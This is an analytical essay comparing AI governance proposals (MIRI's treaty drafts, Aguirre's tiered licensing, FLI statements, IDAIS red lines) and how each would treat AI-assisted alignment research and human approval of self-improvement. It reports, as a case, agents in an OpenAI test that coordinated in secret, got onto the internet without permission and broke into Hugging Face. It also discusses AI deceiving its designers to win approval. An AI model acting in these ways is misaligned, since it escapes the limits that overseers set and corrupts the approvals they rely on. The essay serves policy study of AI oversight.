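An earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is stricter about research. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The earlier version has the same training limits as the November draft but would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with an Executive Council of fifteen states.

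| | Book's treaty | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research on training methods | Restricts any improvement in capabilities or efficiency | Restricts significant gains toward superintelligence and dramatic savings in computation |
| Kinds of AI other than machine learning | Restricts all research into them | Restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence |
| Exceptions for large training runs | Two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | Decision by the technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
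| Approval of monitored runs | Automatic after 30 days unless the agency objects or extends the period | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| List of approved techniques | None | Compulsory above 10²² FLOP |
| Funding of alignment research | Voluntary contributions by states | No clause |

Under Article VIII of the book's treaty, a fix for reward hacking would be Restricted Research if it made a model even slightly better at programming. The agency could still allow it as Controlled Research, but the team would have to accept monitoring. Under the November draft, such a small gain would probably not be enough to restrict the fix.

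The rule on other kinds of AI could do more damage to alignment work. The book's treaty restricts all research into "paradigms beyond machine learning", whatever its purpose and however weak the resulting systems. This would restrict the work of some researchers who hope to make AI safer by building it from parts that people understand instead of training it.

The restriction is in tension with the book's main claim. Scher and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. If that is right, anyone who wants a safe superintelligence will need very different techniques, and the treaty restricts the search for them. A defender of the treaty could reply that other kinds of AI may need far less computation, so one success could make limits on chips and training runs useless. The agency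 might then class the search as Controlled and monitor it.

The November draft allows more of this research, but the difficulty remains. It restricts research on other kinds of AI only where that research would materially advance toward superintelligence, and its notes mention brain-inspired AI and older approaches based on hand-written rules as possible cases. A safe but weak system would be allowed. But anyone hoping to build a safe superintelligence in a new way needs an approach that could eventually reach that level, and the more promising the approach looked, the stronger the case for restricting it would be.

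Article III of the book's treaty lets states make voluntary contributions for research on alignment and interpretability, but it does not exempt this research from any restriction. The November draft, which replaced the new agency with a looser body for coordinating states, omits the clause.

### Running existing models

AI can help with safety research under the November draft mainly because the draft leaves inference largely unrestricted. Using a model to write code for an experiment or label the features inside another model is inference, since it doesn't train the model being used. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, and people with small clusters could do so unmonitored. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk from before the draft came out, Scher (2025) also proposed banning big training runs while allowing inference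 and small experiments. He said this worked for a world in which, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model.

The draft also leaves some room to improve an AI that does research without training it, such as by writing better instructions for an old model or giving it tools for running experiments. The list in Article VIII refers to training methods, and Article II explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. But the notes on Article VIII say a ban should also cover advances in inference algorithms, and the notes on Article XIII say the technical body should watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better.

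This freedom depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement that the AI systems of August 2025 did not "obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence substantially through inference. They added that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference as well as training, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Such controls would be more invasive than anything in the draft.

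The figures for 2026 weaken this judgement but do not refute it. AI has become an important research assistant at Anthropic and OpenAI, but people there apparently cannot yet let it work unsupervised for long.

These figures also come from companies with thousands of employees and enormous computing resources. Under the agreement, a secret project would be limited to small experiments, which would slow down an AI researcher as much as a human one. But it might need only a few people, which is a problem for inspectors because the draft relies on there being few researchers to watch. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. In his talk, Scher said that tracking researchers was feasible only as long as the worry was mainly about humans and not AIs. If AI did most of the research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using a model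 to work on AI development, which he expected to be much harder.

Even small advances in AI research ability, well short of an intelligence explosion, could therefore undermine the allowance for inference. It would be enough for a handful of people with a good model to make steady progress on algorithms without inspectors being able to detect it. Given the evidence from 2026, it is no longer safe to assume that this is impossible, so an agreement negotiated now would probably need at least some monitoring of inference.

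Delay makes the problem worse, because the agreement would allow continued use of every model that existed when it took effect. If it had begun in August 2025, safety researchers would have had only the models of that time to help them. If it began in late 2026, they would have considerably better assistants, but so would anyone doing forbidden research. In the version of their paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still say in the abstract that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but they warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

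Article VII could already justify stricter controls. It is meant to ensure that nobody uses chips in monitored facilities for prohibited activities. It gives large-scale training as an example, but Banned Research is also prohibited, and MIRI's summary says that facilities must be able to confirm that their chips are used for neither. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch off the chips. Inspectors could overlook research done by inference while AI was bad at it, but once AI became good at it, a strict reading could close data centres that safety teams depended on.

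Milder controls would also affect safety research. Many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. Monitoring for forbidden AI research would be harder. A request to explain why a model fails at a task could come from an alignment team or from someone trying to build a stronger model, and the answer might help both. Cautious monitoring would block many such requests, and alignment researchers would lose much of the help that the draft now allows.

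### The unsettled boundary

One of the paper's authors said in an online discussion that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on them. They were replying to a reader who had summarised the article as a committee that decides what counts as research on general AI and then bans it. The reader had no better plan, but worried that a committee under pressure to relax the rules could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary.

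The reader also suggested that researchers might have to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, or that the agreement might ban any system that other people could copy into a different field and use successfully there. The author thought these tests were a reasonable first pass. Alignment research would struggle to pass either one. A method for making language models honest is valuable because it works on every subject the models discuss, so its developers could not name a narrow task to pass the first test, and it would probably fail the second. A boundary based on how general a technique is would need a separate exemption for alignment.

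MIRI's later work has concentrated on how to check that countries obey a ban on research. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt would have to address data as well as computation and algorithms. This could matter for AI-assisted safety research, because the feedback one model writes for training another is data. The November draft restricts such feedback only through its limits on the size of training runs and its rules on methods, but a later agreement might restrict it directly.

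Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. He warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. A review of a safety team's code could show inspectors that the team had used a new training method. The Research Controls division would still have to decide whether the method was allowed, and the November draft gives it no criterion for telling Controlled Research from Banned Research.

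## The Future of Life Institute's limits on general, autonomous systems

MIRI would limit the computation and the research that go into AI. In *Keep The Future Human* (March 2025), Anthony Aguirre also proposes caps on computation, but most of his rules depend on what kind of system a developer builds. A safety team would face fairly light rules for using a model that answers questions or searches for proofs. An agent able to run a whole research project by itself would need government approval, even if the project was about safety.

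Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which published the essay. He writes that the essay reflects his own opinions and is compatible with the institute's official position, but does not state that position. The institute's own texts are much shorter and contain none of his numbers or licensing rules.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence. Aguirre suggests reading it as autonomous general intelligence, because he thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine independence of action, breadth of scope and competence at cognitive tasks. So far only humans have all three to a high degree. An AI that matched people in all of them could replace human workers outright, and people would struggle to control it. Systems with one or two of these properties can still do harm, but Aguirre does not consider them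 inherently unsafe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

An appendix to the essay says when each property counts as strong:

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars qualify, and GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
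- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, and GPT-4 does not.

The test for autonomy covers systems that could easily be made autonomous as well as those that already are. A company could not avoid the limits by having an employee approve each of an agent's actions if it could remove that step in an afternoon.

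Aguirre admits that the properties are hard to keep apart, since greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. It may be especially hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody could easily turn into an agent. He says developers could train models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or build "oracles" that answer questions but avoid those about what action to take.

### Licences and liability

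The appendix sorts AI systems into five tiers. The rules often call for a safety case, which is a developer's evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
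| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus required features such as an off-switch nobody can remove and alignment with human values |
| 4 | Above either cap on computation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

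Only the top tier is banned outright. For a system that is strong in all three properties, a national authority decides whether the developer may go ahead. This is milder than the essay's call to close the "gates" to AGI, partly because Aguirre reserves "full AGI" for systems that match or exceed top experts in essentially all cognitive work, a much higher bar than the one for tier 3. He also seems to expect the required guarantees to act as a ban for now, since nobody knows how to provide them for such a system.

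Passing these rules could take years, so Aguirre wants legislators to start with liability. Anyone who trains or operates a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Each company involved could be held responsible for the harm, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

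A safety team would get no special treatment under this scheme. If its general, autonomous, expert-level agent did damage outside the laboratory, the company would be liable, even if the experiment was about preventing such damage. The licensing rules are less clear about research inside a company, because Aguirre does not say whether in-house use counts as deployment. If it does not, a laboratory with an approved training plan could use its agent for alignment research without the safety case that tier 3 requires. This would be a large gap, because companies can use research agents long before releasing them.

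### The caps on computation

Aguirre proposes two hard but adjustable caps. The total computation that goes into any output of an AI model could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. When the essay came out, the leading models had taken about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so all of them were below the first cap. MIRI's ban on training runs starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of that cap.

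The cap on speed has no counterpart in MIRI's draft, which leaves inference largely unrestricted. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought. The cap would therefore allow the equivalent of about 33,000 copies of it:

10²⁰ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 33,000

Models that reason at length need far more computation. By his rough estimate, o3 used about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to keep pace with one competent person on abstract puzzles, which would use the whole allowance. More efficient models have since made both figures too pessimistic. The cap applies to a whole system of connected networks, so agents working together on an alignment problem would have to share it. The cap would slow all AI-run research once that research became fast enough to reach it.

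Another appendix explains how to count the computation used to make a model, which includes every computation that could have affected the result. If another AI produced some of the training data, that AI's training counts too. This affects the common practice of using one model's feedback to train another. Suppose a chatbot took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and an unrelated model took 5 × 10²⁶. Both are legal, but if the second model grades the chatbot's honesty and the developer trains the chatbot on the grades, the chatbot's total rises to at least 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the cap. A grader built from the same original model as the chatbot would presumably add much less, because the training they share would count only once.

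The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the data. If people substantially rewrote the second model's feedback, that model's training would no longer count toward the chatbot's total, but checking a sample of the feedback would probably not be enough. Developers may also leave out of the count any trial versions of a model that they discarded "on the basis of human judgment". If agents chose which versions to keep, the discarded ones would presumably count. Near the cap, these rules would favour projects in which people do more of the work, although Aguirre does not present them as rules about AI research.

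### Self-improvement

Aguirre treats self-improvement as a series of feedback loops, each faster than the one before. In the slowest, commercial success pays for better hardware over several years. In the next, people use AI to help develop new models, which takes a year or two. AI systems can also generate training data within months and write their own tools within days or weeks. In the last loop, which was not yet possible in early 2025, they improve themselves autonomously. Aguirre expects a runaway once AI systems match human researchers at AI research, and thinks it may already have begun.

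None of his four main measures (computation reporting, computation caps, liability and tiered safety standards) is a separate rule on self-improvement. He comes closest in a footnote, where he writes that it would "also be wise to forbid" developing some intrinsically dangerous systems, including those that can autonomously self-improve, those that replicate and evolve, those designed to escape, and "deliberately deceptive and malicious AI". He may intend this ban to fall under the tiered safety standards, since he says there that licensing should prohibit intrinsically unsafe systems, but the table of tiers does not list the ban.

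As worded, the footnote would allow most of the slower loops. People could still use AI to help develop models or generate training data, as long as no system could keep improving itself without them. The word "can" is a problem because an agent able to set up and launch a training run for another model could do the same for a copy of itself if it had access to the parameters. A strict regulator might therefore forbid any good automated researcher. The item on deception could also affect safety work, because researchers sometimes train a model to deceive to see whether their tests detect it, though they could reply that such a model is not malicious.

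The essay also proposes no limits on research into more efficient algorithms, which is a weakness in a plan that relies on caps. Aguirre concedes that the cap would not be useful for long if the most capable models became more efficient as fast as image recognition has. One study found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He would let an international agency lower the cap, but AI systems could meanwhile legally do the research that made lowering it necessary.

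Aguirre is not necessarily comfortable with this. In another footnote he says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, which bars AI from any major role in improving AI. He describes it as more centralised and prohibitive than his own plan and thinks it would take even more political will.

### What AI may do for safety research

Aguirre is most explicit about using AI for mathematical proof. He wants the US government to fund a large programme in formal verification, which means proving that a program has a certain property, such as a working off-switch. Engineers can do this today for short programs and simple properties. He says the programme can use AI to develop the proofs, and that AI-powered proof software might extend the method to much more complex programs and even to AI systems. He also proposes using AI tools to rewrite existing software so that people can verify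 that it is secure.

Proofs suit his approach because nobody has to trust the AI that finds them. A simple program can check each step of a formal proof, however strange the system that wrote it. But the check does not show whether researchers chose the right property to prove. It is also much easier to express "a person can switch this system off" in mathematics than "this system is honest". AI could therefore help a great deal with guarantees about shutdown or access to computers but very little with other parts of alignment.

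Aguirre's description of Tool AI also gives some direct support to ordinary AI assistance. He lists advanced coding assistants and AI-powered research tools as examples in a table, and writes in the essay's opening summary that AI tools can help people govern powerful AI. He favours systems made of several parts, some AI and some ordinary software, that people can monitor and understand. No single part would come close to AGI, even if the whole system were very general and capable.

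Aguirre does not discuss most AI-assisted alignment research, though, such as using one model to label the features inside another or to write feedback meant to make the other more honest. Such work seems legal under his proposal because his measures depend on the system and not on the task. A general, expert-level model that lacked strong autonomy would be in tier 2, so its developer would have to register it before training and get a safety case approved before deployment. After that, a safety team could presumably use it for any of this work, but by the same reasoning, another team could use it for capability research.

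He says people using such tools should be "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system is doing and should not leave key decisions to it. A researcher who chose the question, approved the experiments and judged the results would meet that condition, but one who only read the final report probably would not. If a system does act autonomously, he wants a numerical estimate of how likely it is to exceed its limits, and a reason to believe the estimate.

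Aguirre rejects the idea of having each generation of AI align the next, all the way to superintelligence. He says there is a strong argument that this plan is circular, since people would need an aligned AI before they could rely on its alignment work. He compares the plan to a fern persuading a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns.

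The analogy illustrates well how intentions can get lost in a long chain. It is less convincing as an argument that every such chain must fail, because a developer can test and retrain each new model, which the fern cannot do with a chief executive. It also has little bearing on a single, limited job such as finding a proof that people then check. Aguirre can therefore consistently support one kind of help and reject the other, but he doesn't say how much of the research AI could take over before he would object.

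He also has less reason than many safety researchers to want faster alignment research, because solving alignment would address only some of his objections to building AGI. He thinks AGI that reliably obeyed its owners would still concentrate power, displace workers and give rival states a reason to attack one another.

### Whether the permitted tools are strong enough

In early 2025, Aguirre could say that AI systems still lagged in autonomy. That is much less true of the agents that now do AI research, so his rules might exclude the systems that safety researchers find most useful. Anthropic has studied whether agents can work as automated researchers, retraining models to reduce common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that now help develop their successors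 could also speed up alignment research.

By the definitions in Aguirre's appendix, such agents are general and can carry out many-step tasks, and the best of them probably match human experts in programming and several sciences. A developer could argue that the agents still need significant oversight because people at OpenAI often have to step in, but that argument gets weaker with each new model. Running the same model as a question-answering assistant would not help the developer much, because the autonomy test also covers systems that can easily be turned into agents.

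A safety team could still apply for approval under tier 3, but the developer would have to show before deployment that the agent was controllable and aligned with human values. Developers who could show this reliably for a general, autonomous, expert-level system would already have solved much of the problem they wanted the agent to work on. The rule makes sense for a product with millions of users, but for an agent confined to one laboratory, a regulator might reasonably accept strong containment in place of proof of alignment. The appendix offers no such alternative.

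The loss would be more serious for some safety research than for other kinds. Aguirre argues that developers can devise a score for nearly any well-defined task and train a narrow system to do it better than people. Some alignment problems fit this description. Anthropic chose common alignment failures for its study partly because many already have public tests, so researchers can measure whether a fix worked. Narrow tools could take over parts of this research, such as searching for questions that make a model lie.

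Other problems have no good way to score solutions, such as how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. Narrow tools would help least with these, but it isn't clear that autonomous agents would do much better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents' mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The rules would probably slow safety research most on problems where results can be scored but progress takes a lot of trial and error. General agents suit this work because they can try many fixes while people check the results. People working with narrower tools could do the same research more slowly. Aguirre accepts a similar delay in medicine. He calls slower cures "a real cost" but still prefers to give human experts better tools. He would presumably say the same of alignment, particularly if his caps had already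 slowed the development of the systems that researchers were trying to make safe.

Better tools without autonomy might also reduce the loss. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a research AI that would not act as an agent. Aguirre suggests that a developer could split its training computation evenly between general training and a narrow range of skills, which might produce a specialist with superhuman ability in its own field and near-human ability elsewhere. Nobody has shown that such a system could do alignment research well while staying out of tier 3. For now, the objection is right that the permitted tools would be weaker than the best agents of 2026, but they would still be useful.

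### The institute's own positions

The Future of Life Institute has become stricter about self-improving AI. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference it organised in 2017, allowed such systems. The principles called for safeguards to keep self-improving AI beneficial and under meaningful human control, according to a summary by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab.

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories also wanted developers to refocus their research on making existing systems safer, easier to interpret and better aligned. The pause would have applied only to training more powerful models, so researchers could have used GPT-4 to help with this work.

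The Future of Life Institute's next major demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was released on 22 October 2025 and had no time limit. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed.

The statement does not specify who or what may do the research that would lead to such a consensus. It neither restricts nor endorses assistance from AI systems below superintelligence. It also does not define "development". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as a call for superintelligence research to stop. If the halt included research on how to control superintelligence, scientists would find it very hard to reach the consensus the statement requires.

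Other signatories evidently expect safety research to continue. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Bengio says scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Stuart Russell says in the same release that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense and simply requires adequate safety measures. Neither mentions a role for AI in the research.

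The consensus requirement would still limit how much of the research AI systems could usefully do, because the results would have to persuade human scientists. A formal proof written by an AI might persuade them if a simple program had checked it. They probably should not be persuaded by a long argument that no person could follow, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists such arguments as one of the risks of automation. Faster research also could not end the prohibition by itself, since the public would have to agree.

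According to the Keep the Future Human website, Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* (2025) explains why superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. He had already made a version of that argument in the earlier essay, where he imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. He was writing about superintelligence, but the director of a laboratory staffed by thousands of fast research agents might have the same problem much sooner, because she could read their summaries but not follow most of their work.

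The institute came closer to a rule on self-improvement with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026). One of its principles bars developers from designing AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", replicate themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The Future of Life Institute signed the preamble, while the other signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so it would be unwise to read the wording as strictly as a statute's.

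Read literally, the principle would allow much AI-assisted alignment research. A model that helps make a different model honest is not improving itself, and a process in which people approve each change is not autonomous. Agents that retrain their own successors without approval would be much harder to defend, since the declaration has no exemption for safety work. Like Aguirre's footnote, the principle might also cover a general research agent that could improve itself, even if nobody built it to do so.

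Another principle requires pre-development review and independent oversight for highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. The overseers must have real authority to prohibit such systems. An AI that does alignment research autonomously would probably need their permission, so the declaration delegates the decision about whether to allow one, much as Aguirre's third tier does. It does not name the overseers or specify the evidence needed for approval.

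The declaration also repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence, with a small change in wording. Scientists now have to agree that its development "can be done" safely, whereas the 2025 statement said "will be done". Research alone might meet the newer condition, while the older one would also require scientists to trust whoever was going to build the system.

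## Scientists' red lines and the condition of human approval

Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 said in a statement issued through IDAIS that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They applied the same rule to creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Unlike ControlAI's plan, which limits how much AI may contribute to research, this red line sets a minimum for what people must contribute. A developer who meets that minimum may use AI for alignment research or any other kind.

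### Who signed the statement and what authority it has

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao are the best-known signatories. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), also names the academy's founding and current chairmen, HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, and two governance scholars, Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and the heads of companies. FAR.AI reports that the officials were enthusiastic, and Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* suggests that their attendance hinted at tacit support.

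The statement has no legal force, and enthusiasm at a meeting does not commit any government to act. The signatories call their red lines a proposal and say the list is incomplete. They want governments to require registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. They also want countries to close their markets to developers from places whose rules fail an international audit.

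IDAIS called for methods to put the red lines into practice before any AI system was likely to cross them. That work is unfinished for human approval. The organisers of a later two-day meeting, where 20 experts discussed the risks of autonomous AI research, wrote that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear.

### The wording of the condition

The signatories wrote that no system should be *able* to improve itself without people, which is stricter than saying that no system should do it. The red line, like Aguirre's footnote on self-improving systems, might therefore forbid a capable research agent that had never tried to retrain itself.

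However, ability also depends on access. An agent that cannot reach its own parameters or a training cluster is unable to improve itself, however skilled it is. On this reading, a laboratory could use very capable agents for safety research as long as its access controls worked. They do not always work. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

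The red line's second sentence covers most cases of an AI working on a different model, which the word "itself" seems to allow. It also makes the meaning of "improve" less important. If one model gives honesty training to another that is about as capable, the result is arguably a new system of similar ability, even if it has gained no skills. The red line could therefore apply to honesty training under either the narrow or the broad sense of "improve". It would not apply if a large model trained a much weaker one, such as a small program for detecting lies.

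Approval and assistance are separate requirements. A manager who approves an agent's plan to retrain a model and then goes home has not assisted, while a technician who gets an agent more computing power without asking anyone has assisted but probably not given approval. The natural reading is that the rule requires both, just as a sign forbidding entry "without a helmet and boots" does. If either were enough, any trivial help would make approval unnecessary, and the signatories would have had little reason to insist that approval be explicit.

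The Beijing condition requires "explicit" approval, so the automatic approval after 30 days in Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would not meet it unless a person had also said yes. The approval must also be "human", so an AI reviewer could not give it. But any human seems to be acceptable, including an employee of the company that wants the new model, since the red line does not reserve the decision for a regulator.

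"Assistance" is the vaguest word in the condition. It could mean designing half of the experiments or just starting the computers. It also implies that the AI does the work and the person helps, which reverses the usual division of labour. As most laboratories describe AI-assisted research, people choose the question and judge the results, which is far more than assistance. The condition is therefore easy to meet when people lead the work, but harder to interpret as their part shrinks.

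### What the red line allows in alignment research

Under the scientists' red lines, a safety team can use a model to write code or grade another model's honesty, as long as people approve any new system and help make it. The wording does not restrict research that creates no new system, such as using an AI only to study another model.

The IDAIS red line does not mention safety research, so this permission is not an express exemption. A team that uses AI under supervision to make a model better at programming has the same permission as the safety team. If agents retrain a model to be honest without anyone's approval, they cross the line despite their good purpose. A government that tightened the condition, for example by requiring a regulator's signature, would also tighten it for safety research unless it wrote an exemption.

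Elsewhere in the statement, the signatories call on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also recommend investing in "automating model evaluation with appropriate human oversight", so that tests for the red lines keep pace with AI development. This is the closest they come to endorsing AI help with safety work. It needs no exception to the red line on self-improvement, because testing a model does not create a new model. They do not say whether AI should also help fix the problems these tests find.

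### How later statements changed the condition

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* brought the idea to a much larger group. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign, which they launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao, and over 90 organisations support it. They urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

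The text of the Global Call does not mention AI that improves itself. The FAQ on the campaign's website gives it as one example of a behaviour that governments could ban. The organisers write that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line and that individual signatories may not share every view in the FAQ. They attribute the example to Chinese and American scientists but word it differently from the Beijing statement.

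| Wording | What AI must not do by itself | What people must provide |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing statement | Copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability | Explicit approval and assistance |
| Global Call, example of a red line | Replicate or significantly improve itself | Explicit authorisation |
| Global Call, summary of the Beijing statement | Replicate or evolve autonomously | Oversight |

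The most important change from the Beijing wording is that the example in the Global Call omits "assistance", so a company could authorise a project and let agents do everything else. The example also allows insignificant improvements without authorisation, which might cover small safety fixes. It has no sentence about creating new systems, so a model that trained a different model as its successor could arguably fall outside it. In each of these respects, the example leaves more room than the Beijing wording for both automated alignment research and automated capability research.

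The organisers do not discuss an exception for safety research. They think a future treaty should rest on a list of prohibitions, ways to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. They suggest that experts and diplomats define the individual red lines, so this group would decide how much AI could help with safety research, if they considered the question at all.

The Dialogues have mostly moved on to other dangers. The first, held in Oxford in 2023, produced a general call for global action on AI safety, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The third, held in Venice in September 2024, came closer to the Beijing red line. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article on the meeting, describes the Venice statement as the most substantive consensus the group had reached. The statement warns of AI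 that surpasses human intelligence.

In Venice the scientists proposed that each country set up an authority to register AI systems. These authorities would agree on red lines and warning signs, such as a system that could copy itself or deceive its creators on purpose, examples given in Meaghan Tobin's report. According to Futurism, the scientists also wanted a shared understanding of what to do when somebody crosses a red line, and international bodies to prepare for emergencies. The Beijing statement had set the condition for self-copying directly, while the Venice proposal would have national authorities negotiate the rule.

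The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems, which bears on approval because a person can hardly give meaningful consent based on false information. The fifth Dialogue, in London in 2026, focused on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions the loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI only as one of the broader challenges ahead. The Beijing sentence of 2024 remains the Dialogues' clearest rule on AI improving AI.

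### How often people would have to approve

Suppose a safety team asks agents to make a model more honest, and the agents train 500 slightly different versions of it in one week. If a person had to approve each version and spent ten minutes on it, the approvals would take about 83 hours, or two working weeks, which is longer than the agents took to run the experiments.

Approving the whole project once would be much quicker, but the person would have to decide before the agents had found a method. A project to make a model more honest could end with a model that was also far better at programming, which nobody had approved. A standing policy would be quicker still. For example, a company might declare that agents may retrain any model below a certain size to make it safer. This is explicit human approval in a sense, but no human has considered the particular system or assisted with the retraining.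 The signatories put their red line under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", and a standing policy could permit most of what that heading describes.

The second sentence is about creating new systems, which suggests that approval should apply to each new system rather than to each change to the code or a whole research programme. For alignment experiments, a developer might approve a batch of trial versions together, on condition that the team deleted them afterwards. A person would then decide separately about any version the company wanted to keep. IDAIS does not specify this, so a legislator would have to.

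Laboratories already leave a lot of work to AI between approvals. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Such supervision probably includes approving a project's aims, but whether it includes assistance depends on what the supervisors do while the AI works. If they only wait for a report, and the AI also delivers a newly trained model of similar ability, the project would fail a strict reading of the Beijing condition.

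### The rubber-stamp objection

In an online discussion of the Global Call, a commenter asked why the campaign's examples left out superintelligence, and doubted that bans on particular behaviours, such as self-replication, would restrain systems that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. The campaign answered that governments also need a red line for the precursors of such systems, and "this is why we have a red line on self-improvement".

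The commenter then pointed out that laboratories already build AI using models that write code, help to design hardware, run evaluations and provide feedback for training other models. Even ordinary training could count as a kind of self-improvement. To leave all this legal, the red line would have to apply only to fully autonomous self-improvement. But a company could then comply by adding a person who rubber-stamped the AI's decisions, which "might not actually slow down an intelligence explosion by all that much". The commenter wondered whether regulators could measure how autonomous a laboratory's research was and allow only "somewhat autonomous" work, and whether even that would do more than delay superintelligence.

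The objection is sound as a criticism of approval alone. A signature takes seconds, and neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call requires the person approving to read anything first. Competition would push companies towards the fastest procedure that still counted as approval. An approval requirement would at least create a record and identify a person whom a court could hold responsible, which might make some managers more careful.

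Requiring human assistance is a better safeguard, because a person who does part of the work learns something about it and limits its speed. The signatories may have added the word "assistance" for this reason, although they do not explain it. The assistance would have to be a substantial part of the research to have this effect, and a regulator would have to decide how large a part is enough, much as with ControlAI's "major role".

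The commenter suggested avoiding the question by setting the limit at a dangerous level of ability. Regulators could test how well AI agents manage long real-world tasks, such as running a small business or a software project, and ban systems that score above a threshold. Alignment researchers could then use permitted systems however they liked. But regulators would have to trust the test, and they would not control how developers got close to the limit. The campaign's argument for stopping precursors is strongest against this proposal, because a system that improves itself quickly could pass the limit between two tests.

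### Approval by someone who cannot follow the work

Even a conscientious approver may be unable to judge what the AI has done. The Beijing condition requires *explicit* approval but does not require that the approval be informed. It has no equivalent of the medical rule that doctors may not rely on a patient's signature if they have failed to explain the operation.

Another of the IDAIS Beijing red lines addresses part of this problem by forbidding any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or is likely to cross the other lines. An AI that got its approval through such deception would break a second rule. But even an honest agent can produce work that is too long or too difficult for the person who has to approve it.

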